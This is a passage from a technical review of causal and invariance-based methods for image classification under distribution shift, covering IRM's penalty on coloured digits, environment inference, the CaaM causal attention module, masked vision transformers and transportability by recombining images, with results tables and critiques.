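3. Colour the digit red or green to match the final label, with an error rate of 10% in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

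A network that follows colour is right for 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images. One that follows shape is right for 75% of both. (Chaibub Neto's coloured digits had no such label noise.)

Some simpler remedies would fail here. Training for the worse of the two environments still favours colour, which is right 80% of the time even in that environment. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, training for the worst case is equivalent to ordinary training with different weights on the environments. Requiring features to have the same distribution in both environments does not exclude colour either, since about half the digits are red in each.

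The penalty can exclude a network that uses only colour. The best fixed confidence for such a network is 85%, which is too low for the environment where colour is right 90% of the time and too high for the other. The two gradients are therefore about −0.087 and +0.087, and their squares add up to 0.015. A network that uses only shape, with a confidence of 75%, has a gradient of zero in both environments, but its loss is higher, at 0.56 per environment against 0.42. The difference in total loss is 0.28, so λ has to exceed about 19 for the shape network to have the lower penalised loss.

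Arjovsky and colleagues used a far larger weight. According to *Fishr* (2021), which reuses their set-up, they ran a random search over 50 trials and chose a λ of about 91,257, with a warm-up of 190 of the 501 training epochs. An independent rerun, *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, came close to the published results, with over 70% accuracy in training and over 60% on the test set. The test accuracy was far above the 10% that relying on colour would give, but below the possible 75%. The rerun needed many adjustments, and its outcome depended on the random seed. When the penalty was too heavy, the network usually gave the same output for every image, and accuracy stayed at 50%. A constant output can reduce the penalty to zero, because no scaling improves it when the classes are balanced.

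The way settings were chosen in the original experiment weakens its comparison of IRM with ordinary training. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, note that the IRM network was selected partly by its accuracy on the test environment, while the settings for ordinary training were chosen arbitrarily. When they reran both methods with random settings and a squared loss, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training. But the network that best met the IRM objective in training, which an engineer without test labels would have to choose, did notably worse on the test set than a predictor that always outputs zero.

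### How many environments, and a case where the penalty backfires

With two environments, a spurious feature could keep the same relation to the label by chance or because the environments are too similar. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that for linear models, if the data have d dimensions and the representation keeps r of them, invariance in training carries over to all environments when there are more than d − r + d/r training environments that differ enough from one another. Discarding 12 directions from a 512-entry feature vector would take 14 environments, and discarding half would take 259. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic because two environments were enough for the digits, but they could not prove a counterpart for nonlinear networks.

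Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski found a similar requirement for a linear model in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020): the number of environments has to exceed the number of dimensions in which the spurious features vary. With fewer, a predictor built on spurious features can satisfy IRM's requirement and have a lower training loss than the causal one. According to Kamath and colleagues' summary, Rosenfeld and colleagues also constructed a solution for nonlinear networks that nearly matches the right one on the training environments but does no better than ordinary training on environments far from them. The construction needs training environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise them.

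Both results concern having too few environments, but Kamath and colleagues found a problem that adding more may not solve. They simplified the coloured-digit task to predicting a label of +1 or −1 from two clues, shape and colour, each also +1 or −1. Shape is wrong 10% of the time in every environment. Colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other, so shape is now the better clue in both. In the test environment, colour is wrong 90% of the time. The losses are half the mean squared error.

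| Method | Training, colour 20% wrong | Training, colour 25% wrong | Test, colour 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact two-level IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Gradient penalty enforced fully | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The exact objective works as intended, but the penalty leads to a higher test loss than no penalty, because a zero gradient is a much weaker condition than invariance. When both clues point to +1, the penalised predictor outputs 0.96, where the correct averages are 0.95 and 0.93 in the two environments. When shape points to +1 and colour to −1, it outputs 0.29, where the correct averages are 0.38 and 0.50. The predictor is too confident in the first case and too cautious in the second. These errors cancel when one scales all the outputs together, so the gradient is zero in both environments even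 though the predictor relies on colour.

Adding training environments in which colour is wrong less than 28% of the time would not change this solution. The penalty selects the right predictor only if colour's average error rate across the environments is between 29% and 71%, so colour must already be a poor clue in training.

The damage in this example is limited because all three trained predictors give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in confidence. Each follows shape when the clues conflict. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on digits with these error rates, IRMv1 did about as badly as ordinary training. IRMv1's failure became clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately, as the theory assumes.

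In finite samples, even a truly invariant feature has slightly different error rates, such as 24.5% in one sample and 25.5% in another. Only a constant predictor, which is useless, then satisfies the gradient condition exactly. A moderate λ allows for such differences, but in 2021 Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

Sometimes the environments do not expose the spurious feature. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used coloured digits with two colours for each label and divided them into environments in two ways. The first division had four environments, each with a fixed colour per label. The second had two environments, with each label's colours in a ratio of 60 to 40 in one and 40 to 60 in the other. IRM never did better than ordinary training, while a network trained on greyscale images worked perfectly. This is what one would expect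 if the two labels shared no colours, because colour would then identify the label in every environment and be as invariant as shape.

### Why a single pool of images cannot settle the matter

Many image collections don't record which environment each image came from, and in general, no algorithm can recover the environments from the pooled data alone. An example with invented numbers shows why. Two clues, A and B, each agree with the label for 80% of a pool of 10,000 images.

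| | Images in the pool |
|---|---|
| Both clues agree with the label | 6,400 |
| Only A agrees | 1,600 |
| Only B agrees | 1,600 |
| Neither agrees | 400 |

The pool may have come from two countries that contributed equal numbers of images. If A was right 80% of the time in both, while B was right 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other, then A is the stable clue. But the same pool would result if B had been right 80% of the time in both countries and A had varied. The table is identical in both cases, so no algorithm can use it to tell which one is true, however large the pool. Knowing which country each image came from would settle the question.

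In *ZIN: When and How to Learn Invariance Without Environment Partition?* (2022), Yong Lin and co-workers proved more generally that learning invariant features without environment labels is impossible unless one adds assumptions or further information. An algorithm that divides the data by itself needs such an assumption, for example that the feature a network learns first is the spurious one. That assumption would hold for the digits and trucks of Shah and colleagues but fail wherever the causal feature is the simpler one. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a random split doesn't help either, because the resulting environments have the same distribution, and that splitting on a chosen variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance one wants to find.

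Dropping the class labels as well makes the problem harder. Locatello and co-workers (2019) proved that separating factors requires some supervision. For example, suppose two independent factors, animal size and brightness, each follow a standard bell curve and together determine the image. The mixed factors (size + brightness)/√2 and (size − brightness)/√2 are also independent, follow the same bell curve, and determine the image equally well. A network that learned them would fit every image perfectly, so the images alone could not show that it had mixed size and brightness. Locatello and co-workers proved that such alternatives exist for any set of independent factors.

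*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* lists three kinds of information that earlier work has used to break the tie:

- Auxiliary variables, such as environment labels, reveal which relations change from place to place.
- Paired views show the same content under different conditions. Designers often make them by altering an image's colours or cropping it, and so decide for themselves which features count as incidental.
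- Interventions change one factor directly, as when someone photographs the same cow on grass and then on sand.

Each of these also relies on an assumed causal graph. Environment labels show that P(Y|C) differs between two hospitals, but not whether the feature is spurious or the disease is more common at one of them.

### Choosing the graph from the data

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, from October 2026, tries to remove that assumption by selecting the graph during training. It considers three graphs and matches each to a requirement on the learned features:

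- If the label causes the features, their distribution within each class should be the same in every environment.
- If the features cause the label, P(Y|features) should be the same. This is IRM's requirement.
- In a third graph, one part of the image causes the label, the label causes another part, and a hidden variable affects both the label and that second part. The overall distribution of the features should then be the same.

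For each requirement, the method computes a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only if the requirement holds. It then trains the network to lower both its prediction error and a weighted average of the three measures, with the most weight on the smallest. During training, these weights concentrate on the requirement that is easiest to meet without losing accuracy. The method uses this weighting because, in theory, accurate features can satisfy only the requirement of the true graph.

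On artificial data with three environments and 5,000 samples, the method picked the right graph in at least 95% of runs. With 500 samples, it identified the label-causes-features graph in 68% of runs. In one test with 2,000 samples, accuracy rose from 71.5% with two environments to 89% with three and 96.5% with four. On data simulated from published causal networks, the method was right in 75% to 95% of runs.

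The evidence from images is weaker. On coloured digits, the method reached 45.2% accuracy in the test environment, against 27.2% for ordinary training and 21.3% for IRM. This was the best result of the methods compared, but it was below the 50% expected from guessing, even though the researchers chose the penalty weight by its accuracy on the test environment. They say IRM scored poorly because it assumes the wrong graph. This is doubtful, because IRM exceeded 60% on such digits elsewhere, and the gap between IRM and ordinary training is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of over 11 points for both methods. The researchers searched penalty weights from 0.5 to 5. If their IRM baseline used the same range, the penalty was too weak to favour shape even in the simple comparison above.

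The coloured digits are also a poor test of whether a method can find the graph. Shape has the same overall distribution, the same distribution within each class and the same P(Y|shape) in both training environments, so it meets all three requirements. Kamath and colleagues note that drawing an image first and then its noisy label gives the same data as drawing the label first. The method chose "label causes features" in 92% of runs, but these data cannot show that the choice was right.

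In a more realistic test, the researchers trained the method on three of four picture styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and had it classify objects in the remaining one. With the backbone frozen, average accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 62.2% for ordinary training, and accuracy on two other collections improved by 4.4 and 3.1 points. The advantage disappeared when they trained the whole network and tested it on photographs, where the method scored 95.0% and ordinary training scored 95.1%. In the selected graph, features caused the label when the omitted style was photographs or cartoons, and the label caused the features when it was paintings or sketches. None of the three requirements held exactly in any of the four cases, so the paper describes the selected graph as the closest available one, not the true one.

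### When the label's own mechanism changes

All the methods so far need some relation involving the label to stay fixed as a whole. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, published in November, ask for less. They allow the mechanism that produces the label to change, which Peters and co-workers' argument rules out, and require only that P(Y|X) split into two parts:

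Pₑ(Y = y | x) = ρ_y(x, ψₑ(x))

The function ρ is the same in all environments, so one can learn it from labelled training data. The function ψ differs between environments but does not involve the label, so one can estimate it from unlabelled data in the new environment.

Such a split exists if the label has an effect that works the same way in every environment. Suppose that, for some fixed x, a sensor reads 10 on average when the class is 1 and 4 when the class is 2, in every environment. In a new environment, the unlabelled readings at that x average 5.5. If p is the probability of class 1, then 10p + 4(1 − p) = 5.5, so p is 0.25. This calculation uses no labels from the new environment, and it works regardless of why class 1 has become rarer there. The method needs one fewer such effect than there are classes, although Goddard and Xiang also offer a version that needs only one because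 it assumes a formula for the class probabilities.

In simulations with two classes, the method averaged about 95% accuracy, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network and 50% for an earlier invariance method. Goddard and Xiang also used data from a tabletop optical instrument whose sensors measure light that has passed through two polarising filters. The task was to classify the brightness of the green part of a lamp as low, medium or high, and the environments differed in how bright it tended to be. The neural-network version of their method outperformed every alternative they tried, for all three choices of test environment.

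These experiments used only a few measured variables. The algorithm tries every way of assigning them to the roles of stable effect and input, which quickly becomes infeasible as the number of variables grows. To use it on photographs, a network would first have to extract a few suitable variables. The method also requires features that are effects of the label. A radiograph may contain several effects of a disease that look the same at every hospital. But if annotators produced the labels by looking at finished photographs, nothing in the image is an effect of the label, and the method cannot be used.

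## Separating object from context with attention

*Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a network for photograph collections that have no environment labels. Its causal attention module (CaaM) splits an image's features into an object stream and a context stream. In place of labels, it uses the context stream to sort the training images into groups, then trains the object stream to predict equally well in every group.

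### Splitting the features

CaaM takes its attention map from CBAM, a common attention module for convolutional networks, which computes a score z for each entry of the features x. An ordinary CBAM network multiplies x by sigmoid(z), a number between 0 and 1, and uses only the result. CaaM also keeps the remainder:

c = sigmoid(z) · x
s = sigmoid(−z) · x

Since sigmoid(−z) equals 1 − sigmoid(z), the two streams add up to x. A feature with a value of 5 and a score of 2 contributes 4.4 to c and 0.6 to s. In the ResNet-18 version, the last two blocks of the network each make this split, and a layer between them merges the streams. At test time, the network classifies from the final c alone.

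Three losses train the network, each with its own linear classifier (f, g or h):

minimise XE(f, c + s) + IL(g, c, groups) + XE(h, s)

XE is the usual classification loss. The first term trains the two streams to predict the label together, using any clues that work. The second, the invariant loss, trains c to predict the label with a classifier that suits every group. Wang and colleagues present this loss with IRM's gradient penalty, but in practice they train a separate classifier for each group, penalise differences between the classifiers' weights, and use the average classifier at test time. The third term trains h to predict the label from s. They hold s fixed during this step, so the third loss does not affect what s contains, which is whatever the attention map has left out of c.

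The transformer version works on image patches. For each patch, a vision transformer scores the match with every patch and then averages the patches' contents, weighted by the softmax of the scores. CaaM computes c this way and computes s from the same scores with their signs reversed. For three patches with scores of 2, 0 and −1, the weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 in c, and 0.04, 0.26 and 0.71 in s. Unlike the sigmoid weights, a patch's weights in c and s do not add up to the same total for every patch, so the middle patch has little influence on either stream.

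### Sorting the images into groups

After each round of training, CaaM regroups the images. A table holds each training image's probability of belonging to each of four groups. To find the grouping under which predictions from s are least stable, the algorithm keeps h and s fixed and adjusts the table to maximize the invariant loss of h, this time using IRM's gradient penalty.

The cows and camels show why this can work. Suppose s contains only the background, and h answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand with 95% confidence. If the images are split into two groups at random, 95% is the right confidence in both, and the penalty is zero. But if one group holds the 9,500 animals on their usual background and the other holds the 500 exceptions, h's confidence is slightly too low in the first group, and h is wrong about every image in the second. The gradients are then about −0.15 and 2.80,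 and the penalty is 7.8. Maximising the penalty therefore separates the typical photographs from the exceptions. In the next round, a c stream that used the background would need opposite classifiers in the two groups, whereas the animal's outline predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in both.

Wang and colleagues make the first grouping with an ordinarily trained network, then alternate between the minimising and maximising steps for 5 to 20 rounds. They treat each group as one value of the confounder in the back-door formula, so groupings from several rounds cover more contexts than a single grouping could.

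### The case against human context labels

Some collections come with context labels, but making one group per context is a problem because some combinations of object and context hardly exist. There are few photographs of fish in the sky, so a classifier trained on the "sky" group learns little about fish except that they are absent. The back-door formula requires every combination in the sum to be possible, a condition called positivity. When Wang and colleagues tested an earlier grouping method, its accuracy stayed fairly level with two to four groups but dropped sharply with one group per context.

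Merging contexts into larger groups restores the missing combinations, but it can also cause an invariance penalty to discourage the network from using helpful features. Wang and colleagues call this over-adjustment. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and only birds have wings. In a "sky and grass" group, 90% of the birds have their wings spread, compared with 10% in a "water and ground" group. An image with spread wings always shows a bird, but an image without them has about a 1% chance of showing a bird in the first group and a 9% chance in the second. Because of this difference, the penalty would treat wings as an unstable feature.

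Their derivation treats wings as a mediator M between image and label (X → M → Y). If context and mediator are independent given the image, the back-door formula becomes:

P(Y|do(X)) = Σₛ Σₘ P(Y|X, s, m) P(m|X) P(s)

If the groups mix context with wings, P(m|X, s) replaces P(m|X). Wang and colleagues conclude that P(m|X, s) is then a false estimate, which cuts the useful path through M.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the algebra does not prove it. Summing the second expression over m gives back Σₛ P(Y|X, s) P(s), which is the correct formula whenever S is a valid set of confounders, even if S and M are correlated. If the photograph shows whether the wings are spread, X already determines m, and the two expressions are equal. The harm arises because a group that stands partly for "wings spread" is partly a mediator, and back-door adjustment does not allow averaging over mediators.

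### Results on unfamiliar contexts

Wang and colleagues tested CaaM mainly on NICO, a collection of nearly 25,000 photographs with a label for the object and another for its context. According to *Multi-layer Representation Learning for Robust OOD Image Classification* (2022), it has ten animal and nine vehicle classes, each in nine or ten contexts. The CaaM experiments used the animals, with three difficulties built in:

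- Seven contexts per animal appear in training, with steeply falling frequencies. The sampling keeps all the available images for the first context, 14% for the fourth and 2% for the seventh.
- Three more contexts per animal appear only in the test.
- The most common context differs between animals as far as possible. Most of the dogs are on grass, the cats on snow and the horses on a beach.

Some of NICO's "contexts" describe the animal itself. The bears' training contexts include "black" and "brown", and "white" appears only in the test set. For birds, "flying" is a context, so a label meant to mark the surroundings also marks spread wings.

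The second test set was ImageNet-A, the collection of photographs that earlier networks misclassified. For this test, the networks trained on nine broad ImageNet classes. The "given groups" in the table come from the context labels on NICO and from automatic clustering by texture on ImageNet.

| ResNet-18 with | NICO animals | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.61% | 33.67% |
| Ordinary attention (CBAM) | 42.46% | 34.31% |
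| Mixup | 41.46% | 37.71% |
| IRM, given groups | 41.46% | 33.52% |
| CaaM, given groups | 45.77% | 35.60% |
| CaaM, its own groups | 46.62% | 38.55% |

CaaM scored highest on both sets. It also did slightly better than ordinary training on standard ImageNet validation images, at 96.19% against 95.00%, so in this case robustness did not reduce accuracy on familiar images. On ImageNet-A, however, most of the gain did not require causal separation. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, came within a percentage point of CaaM and did better than the version of CaaM with given groups.

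The differences on NICO need some caution. Nearly all the accuracies are multiples of 1/1,300, so the test set probably had 1,300 images. CaaM then labelled 52 more of them correctly than ordinary training did. Each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points, and the table gives no spread between training runs. Wang and colleagues also argue that ordinary attention does harm in unfamiliar contexts, but on this test set the evidence for that is two images. (On the validation images the gap was larger, at 1.6 points.)

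The transformer gained less. A small vision transformer, T2T-ViT-7, went from 35.62% to 37.61% on NICO and from 31.28% to 32.38% on ImageNet-A.

With groups made from NICO's context labels and no grouping game, the convolutional version of CaaM reached 45.77% accuracy, 3.3 points above ordinary attention. Letting the network make its own groups added 0.85 points, or 11 images. For the transformer, the difference was a single image. The learned groups should have helped more if the coarse human groups had done serious damage by removing wings and other useful parts. Groups still matter, because accuracy fell to 43.38% with random ones. Restarting the network's weights in every round gave 44.46%. The number of groups made little difference, with 44.92% for two and 45.74% for eight.

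CaaM improved on ordinary attention by 9.64% in each animal's three most common contexts and by 13.37% in the seven others. These must be relative increases, since overall accuracy rose by only four points. The larger gain in the rare contexts is consistent with the network relying less on the background.

Wang and colleagues also measured what share of the most strongly attended pixels in ImageNet images fell inside a box drawn around the object. For the convolutional network, this share rose from 69.73% with ordinary attention to 78.37% with CaaM, and for the transformer from 55.36% to 58.83%. However, a box also contains some background, and the location of the attention does not show which pixels influenced the features there. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found that the patches where a transformer's internal feature is most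 active are often not the patches that cause the activity, because self-attention mixes information from the whole image.

In *Meta-Causal Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) at Shandong University reran CaaM on NICO++, a larger successor to NICO with about 200,000 images in 80 categories. They used ResNet-18 on a small subset and on the two tracks of a public competition.

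| | Small subset | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2,870 | 88,866 | 57,425 |
| Ordinary training | 45.93% | 58.07% | 47.11% |
| Ordinary attention (CBAM) | 45.47% | 65.35% | 58.71% |
| Mixup | 49.06% | 66.47% | 56.25% |
| CaaM | 46.44% | 72.93% | 66.44% |

On the large sets, CaaM's advantage, including over Mixup, was much bigger than in the original paper. On the small subset, CaaM beat ordinary training by half a point, and Mixup did clearly better than CaaM. The Shandong researchers suspected that the groups CaaM creates were too uneven in size, leaving some classifiers with only a few images. Balancing the groups raised accuracy on the small subset by one point, to 47.46%, so unevenness probably explains only part of the problem. Replacing CaaM's several classifiers with one that trains on small tasks drawn from each group helped more, and the two changes together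 raised accuracy to 52.02%.

### What decides which stream gets the object

Two complementary maps can carry the same information. If every score z is 0, c and s both equal half of x, and each contains all the information in x. Even a weight of 0.01 only shrinks a feature, and a later layer can enlarge it again. The formula guarantees that c and s add up to x, but training would have to make them independent.

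The architecture also does not determine which stream gets the object. Wang and colleagues argue that the alternating steps reinforce each other, since better groups lead to a purer c, which leaves a purer s, which leads to better groups. Their proof assumes that the features consist of a causal part and a confounding part, and that the causal part is stable across all groups. It shows that the right separation would persist once reached, but not that training will reach it.

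With the cows and camels, the reverse arrangement would persist too. If s contains the outline, the maximising step puts the animals with typical outlines in one group and those with misleading outlines in the other. The outline is then unstable across the groups, while the background predicts the animal correctly 95% of the time in both, so c learns the background. The classification part of the invariant loss is 0.20 per group, lower than the 0.50 in the intended arrangement. The starting point favours the intended arrangement, because the first groups come from an ordinary network, which relies on the background in this collection.

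The CaaM paper does not test a case where the starting network relies on the object, but EIIL, a closely related method, has been tested in such a case. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) introduced EIIL, which also makes groups by maximising an invariance penalty for a biased network, but does so only once. The paper's analysis shows that the groups are most informative if that network uses only the spurious feature. If the network uses a mixture of spurious and other features, the groups may still be useful, but this is not guaranteed.

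Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that learning invariance without environment labels needs further assumptions. They also ran EIIL on two versions of the coloured digits. In the usual version, shape is the stable clue but colour is the stronger one in training. EIIL reached 67.2% accuracy in the test environment, against 14.5% for ordinary training. In the other version, colour was both the stable clue and the stronger one. There EIIL reached only 17.8%, against 80.1% for ordinary training, because it had discarded colour.

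*Class Is Invariant to Context and Vice Versa* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a later paper that shares two authors with CaaM, makes a similar criticism. It argues that a classifier trained to predict the label cannot cleanly reveal the context, because its mistakes may come from a misleading background or from having learned the object poorly. Qi, Tang and colleagues expect this confusion to be worst when the data are only mildly biased. One of the methods they tested gives more weight to images that a deliberately biased classifier gets wrong. On coloured digits, it raised accuracy from 20.4% to 56.8% when 99.9% of each class had the same colour. When 95% did, accuracy rose only from 85.7% to 86.8%.

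Qi and colleagues instead propose learning the context by treating each class as an environment. Their context network learns to tell images of the same class apart, using features that work equally well within every class. Grass can distinguish one dog photograph from another and one cat photograph from another, but "is a dog" cannot distinguish dog photographs because it is true of all of them. Weights based on this context estimate gave 66.7% and 92.2% on the same two sets of digits. The method could still wrongly treat an animal's pose or colour as context, as NICO's labels do.

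### Masks on pretrained networks

CaaM's networks were small, so its 2021 results are weak evidence about the pretrained transformers that have since become common. More recent attention-based designs use pretrained transformers without the grouping game.

*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways for background information to leak through an attention map. Models usually compute the map late, when the features at the animal's position already contain information from the rest of the image. The map is also soft, so no position has a weight of exactly zero. CaaM has both properties.

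Aniraj and colleagues' network, iFAM, uses two transformers based on DINOv2, a model pretrained on images without labels. The first processes the whole image and selects the patches that belong to the object. The second classifies the image from those patches alone, because the network sets attention to and from the other patches to zero. They trained iFAM on photographs of 200 bird species, then tested it on the same species against misleading backgrounds.

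| Design | Usual backgrounds | Misleading backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen, no mask | 89.2% | 76.6% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned, no mask | 91.6% | 68.4% |
| Late mask from a supervised segmentation model | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| Early mask from a supervised segmentation model | 91.4% | 88.8% |
| iFAM (early mask, learned from class labels) | 90.4% | 86.2% |

Even with a mask from a model trained to outline objects, late masking did no better than frozen features without a mask. Late masking also did worse in ablations of iFAM. Removing the second transformer, which leaves a late mask, reduced accuracy on misleading backgrounds from 86.1% to 76.0%, while making the early mask soft reduced it only to 85.7%. CaaM also splits features late, in the last blocks of its network, so its c stream could contain a lot of background even if its attention were perfectly placed.

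iFAM still has to find the object. It does so with training losses that favour coherent parts which recur across images, and without these losses accuracy fell to 80.2%. They do not always pick out the right things. On a set of cats and dogs in which most of the training cats were indoors, one of eight learned parts captured indoor surroundings. Accuracy on the hardest group of images was 78.8%, and rose to 81.7% when the researchers removed that part by hand.

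van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, return to the pair of softmax weights in CaaM's transformer, but subtract the second set from the first instead of making a separate stream. They set negative results to almost zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. In the three-patch example, the first patch would get practically all the weight. They report sharper attention on objects, less reliance on shortcuts and better accuracy under distribution shift, for networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. The method has no groups or labels that would identify a spurious patch, so it can only strengthen preferences that the network has already learned. If the first patch shows grass, the subtraction sharpens the attention on grass.

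Other methods get the missing information from people. Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki (2025), in *Learning Object Focused Attention*, add a training loss that confines attention to patches of the same object class. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, train a separate network to tell foreground from background, using a few hundred images whose patches people have labelled. Such labels show where the object is, so they are useful even when every cow in the collection stands on grass and grouping by context cannot help.

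General-purpose segmentation models now outline objects well without task-specific training, but a classifier that uses these outlines still needs a way to choose the relevant object. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut out each object in an image, placed it on a grey background and classified it with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They tested this on Waterbirds, a set of land and water birds in which some birds appear on the wrong background. On the hardest combination of bird and background, CLIP was right 83.6% of the time with whole images. With cut-outs, accuracy rose to 96.0% when the true label helped to choose the object, but only to 86.8% when the choice depended on the classifiers' confidence. The 96.0% somewhat overstates the benefit of cut-outs, since picking the one that best fits the right answer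 would help any classifier. On a set of ImageNet objects with random backgrounds, choosing by confidence reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 88.6%.

Rubinstein and colleagues also used the cut-outs to check how much of an accuracy drop the background explains. CounterAnimals contains wildlife photographs with common backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow, and with unusual ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP was 15.0 points less accurate on the photographs with unusual backgrounds. When the researchers replaced every background with grey, again using the true label to help choose the object, the gap was still 8.5 points. More than half of the original gap therefore seems to come from the animals in those photographs being harder to recognise.

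## Estimating causal effects by recombining images

CaaM sorts existing photographs into groups, so it can only use combinations of object and context that appear in some photograph. The back-door formula also requires images of each cow on backgrounds where nobody photographed it. Some networks approximate these missing images by combining the features of one image with pieces of another. Other methods create actual pictures, either with a generative model or by cutting objects out and pasting them onto other backgrounds.

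### Borrowing the background from another image

*Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition* (Mao, Xia and colleagues, 2022) studies which relations between image and label carry over from one setting to another, a property called transportability. In its graph, a hidden concept U, such as "has flippers", affects both the image X and the label Y. Nuisance factors such as the background affect only the image. The image also affects the label, because annotators look at it when choosing the label. A switch S, with an arrow into X, represents the setting. It can change how concepts and backgrounds combine into images, but not the concepts or how people label images.

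P(Y|X) does not carry over from one setting to the other, because of the path S → X ← U → Y. Two arrows meet at X, so S gives information about Y along this path only once X is known. For example, a photograph of an indistinct bird over water probably shows a waterbird if water usually accompanies waterbirds in that setting, but suggests a landbird if water usually accompanies landbirds. An intervention do(X) removes every arrow into X, including the one from S, so P(Y|do(X)) is the same in both settings.

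Mao and colleagues also prove that images and labels alone do not determine P(Y|do(X)). They add three assumptions:

- Decomposition: an image consists of causal factors Z, such as the shape of a bird, and lower-level content W, such as patches of blue or the texture of feathers. W influences Z and shares hidden causes with the label, but Z has no hidden causes in common with the label.
- Sufficient representation: a network can turn the image into a representation R that differs whenever Z differs.
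- Selective prediction: given R from an image x and a second image x′, the classifier predicts what an annotator would say about the Z of x combined with the W of x′.

The derivation then takes four steps.

1. By decomposition, P(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(z, w)).
2. With Z held fixed, changing W by hand does not affect the label, so this equals P(y|do(z)).
3. W blocks every back-door path from Z to Y, so this equals Σ P(y|z, w′) P(w′), summed over w′.
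4. The other two assumptions replace z with r, and w′ with x′:

P(y|do(x)) = Σᵣ P̂(r|x) Σₓ′ P̂(y|r, x′) P(x′)

The hats mark probabilities that come from networks. R stands in for Z, although it may also contain the background, and x′ stands in for W, although it also shows an object. The classifier therefore has to be designed to ignore any background in R and the object in x′.

R comes from a network trained without labels or from an ordinary pretrained one. The classifier receives x′ only as a bag of patches, which destroys the overall shape of the object. A few layers with random weights process the patches, and a small two-layer network combines the result with R. During training, x′ is a random image of the same class as x. At test time, the method draws 10 samples of R, pairs each with 256 training images of any class, and averages the 2,560 predictions.

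Patches from another waterbird photograph usually show water too, so the classifier can learn about water from the patches and should need R only for the shape. At test time every image gets the same mixture of patches, so water no longer makes one answer more likely.

The method depends mostly on selective prediction, which could easily fail. The training loss does not stop the classifier from also using the water in R. Nagarajan and colleagues' analysis of gradient descent suggests that it would, since early training gives weight to every clue that agrees with the label, even if it is redundant. The pairs also differ between training and testing. With ten equally common classes, nine in ten test pairs combine two different classes, which never happened in training.

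Step 3 also requires positivity, meaning that each w′ must be able to occur with each z. If the patches of an image completely determined the shape in it, every w′ would occur with only one z, and the sum would be undefined. None of the three assumptions rules this out.

### How much the averaging adds

Mao and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds and on Waterbirds. They compared it with ordinary training and with RSC, which suppresses the features a network currently relies on most. They also ran their own network with a single prediction in place of the average. For Waterbirds, the shifted column gives accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background.

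| Method | Digits, usual colours | Digits, shifted | Birds, usual | Birds, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.5% | 8.3% | 97.3% | 52.0% |
| RSC | 96.6% | 20.6% | 95.6% | 49.7% |
| Mao and colleagues, single prediction | 97.4% | 38.8% | 96.8% | 71.6% |
| Mao and colleagues, averaged | 82.9% | 51.4% | 96.8% | 77.9% |

On the birds, the method slightly outperformed GDRO (76.9%), which minimizes loss on the worst-performing group and requires a group label for each image. On the digits, IRM reached 18.5% under distribution shift, and GenInt, an earlier method that trains on generated images, reached 29.6%.

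Most of the improvement came without the averaging over x′ that the derivation justifies. A single prediction gained 20 of the 26 points on the birds and about 30 of the 43 on the digits, so the two-input design and its training matter more than the averaging. On the digits, averaging added another 13 points under shift but lost more than 14 on the usual colours.

The averaging mattered more on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Rendition, which contain sketches, cartoons and other depictions of ImageNet classes. Mao and colleagues used three representations trained without labels. With all three, on both test sets, a single prediction did worse than ordinary training and the average did better, by only 0.4 to 2.1 points. With representations from ordinary supervised networks, the method gained 5 to 9 points over ordinary training. RSC gained nearly as much, and on ImageNet-Rendition it beat the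 method with two of the three networks. On ImageNet photographs with deliberately misleading backgrounds, the method gained 0.4 to 3.4 points, and accuracy stayed below 30%.

### Adding the training data to the graph

Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie (2024), in *Robust Domain Generalisation with Causal Invariant Bayesian Neural Networks*, object that Mao and colleagues' graph leaves out the training data D. A network's weights depend on D, and D depends on the same hidden factors as the test image and its label. Their formula therefore averages over the weights w as well:

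P(y|do(x), D) = ∫ P(w|D) ∫ P(r|x, w, D) ∫ P(x′|D) P(y|x′, r, w, D) dx′ dr dw

According to their graph, the first two factors carry over to a new setting. The third, the distribution of images, does not, but unlabelled images from the new setting are enough to estimate it. The fourth, P(y|x′, r, w, D), makes the prediction, and the graph does not guarantee that it carries over. Gendron and colleagues argue that it may, since the path that would prevent this might be absent when the training and test settings differ. The method depends on the fourth factor carrying over. If r still contains the meadow, that factor will change from place to place just as P(Y|X) does, and averaging over weights will not help.

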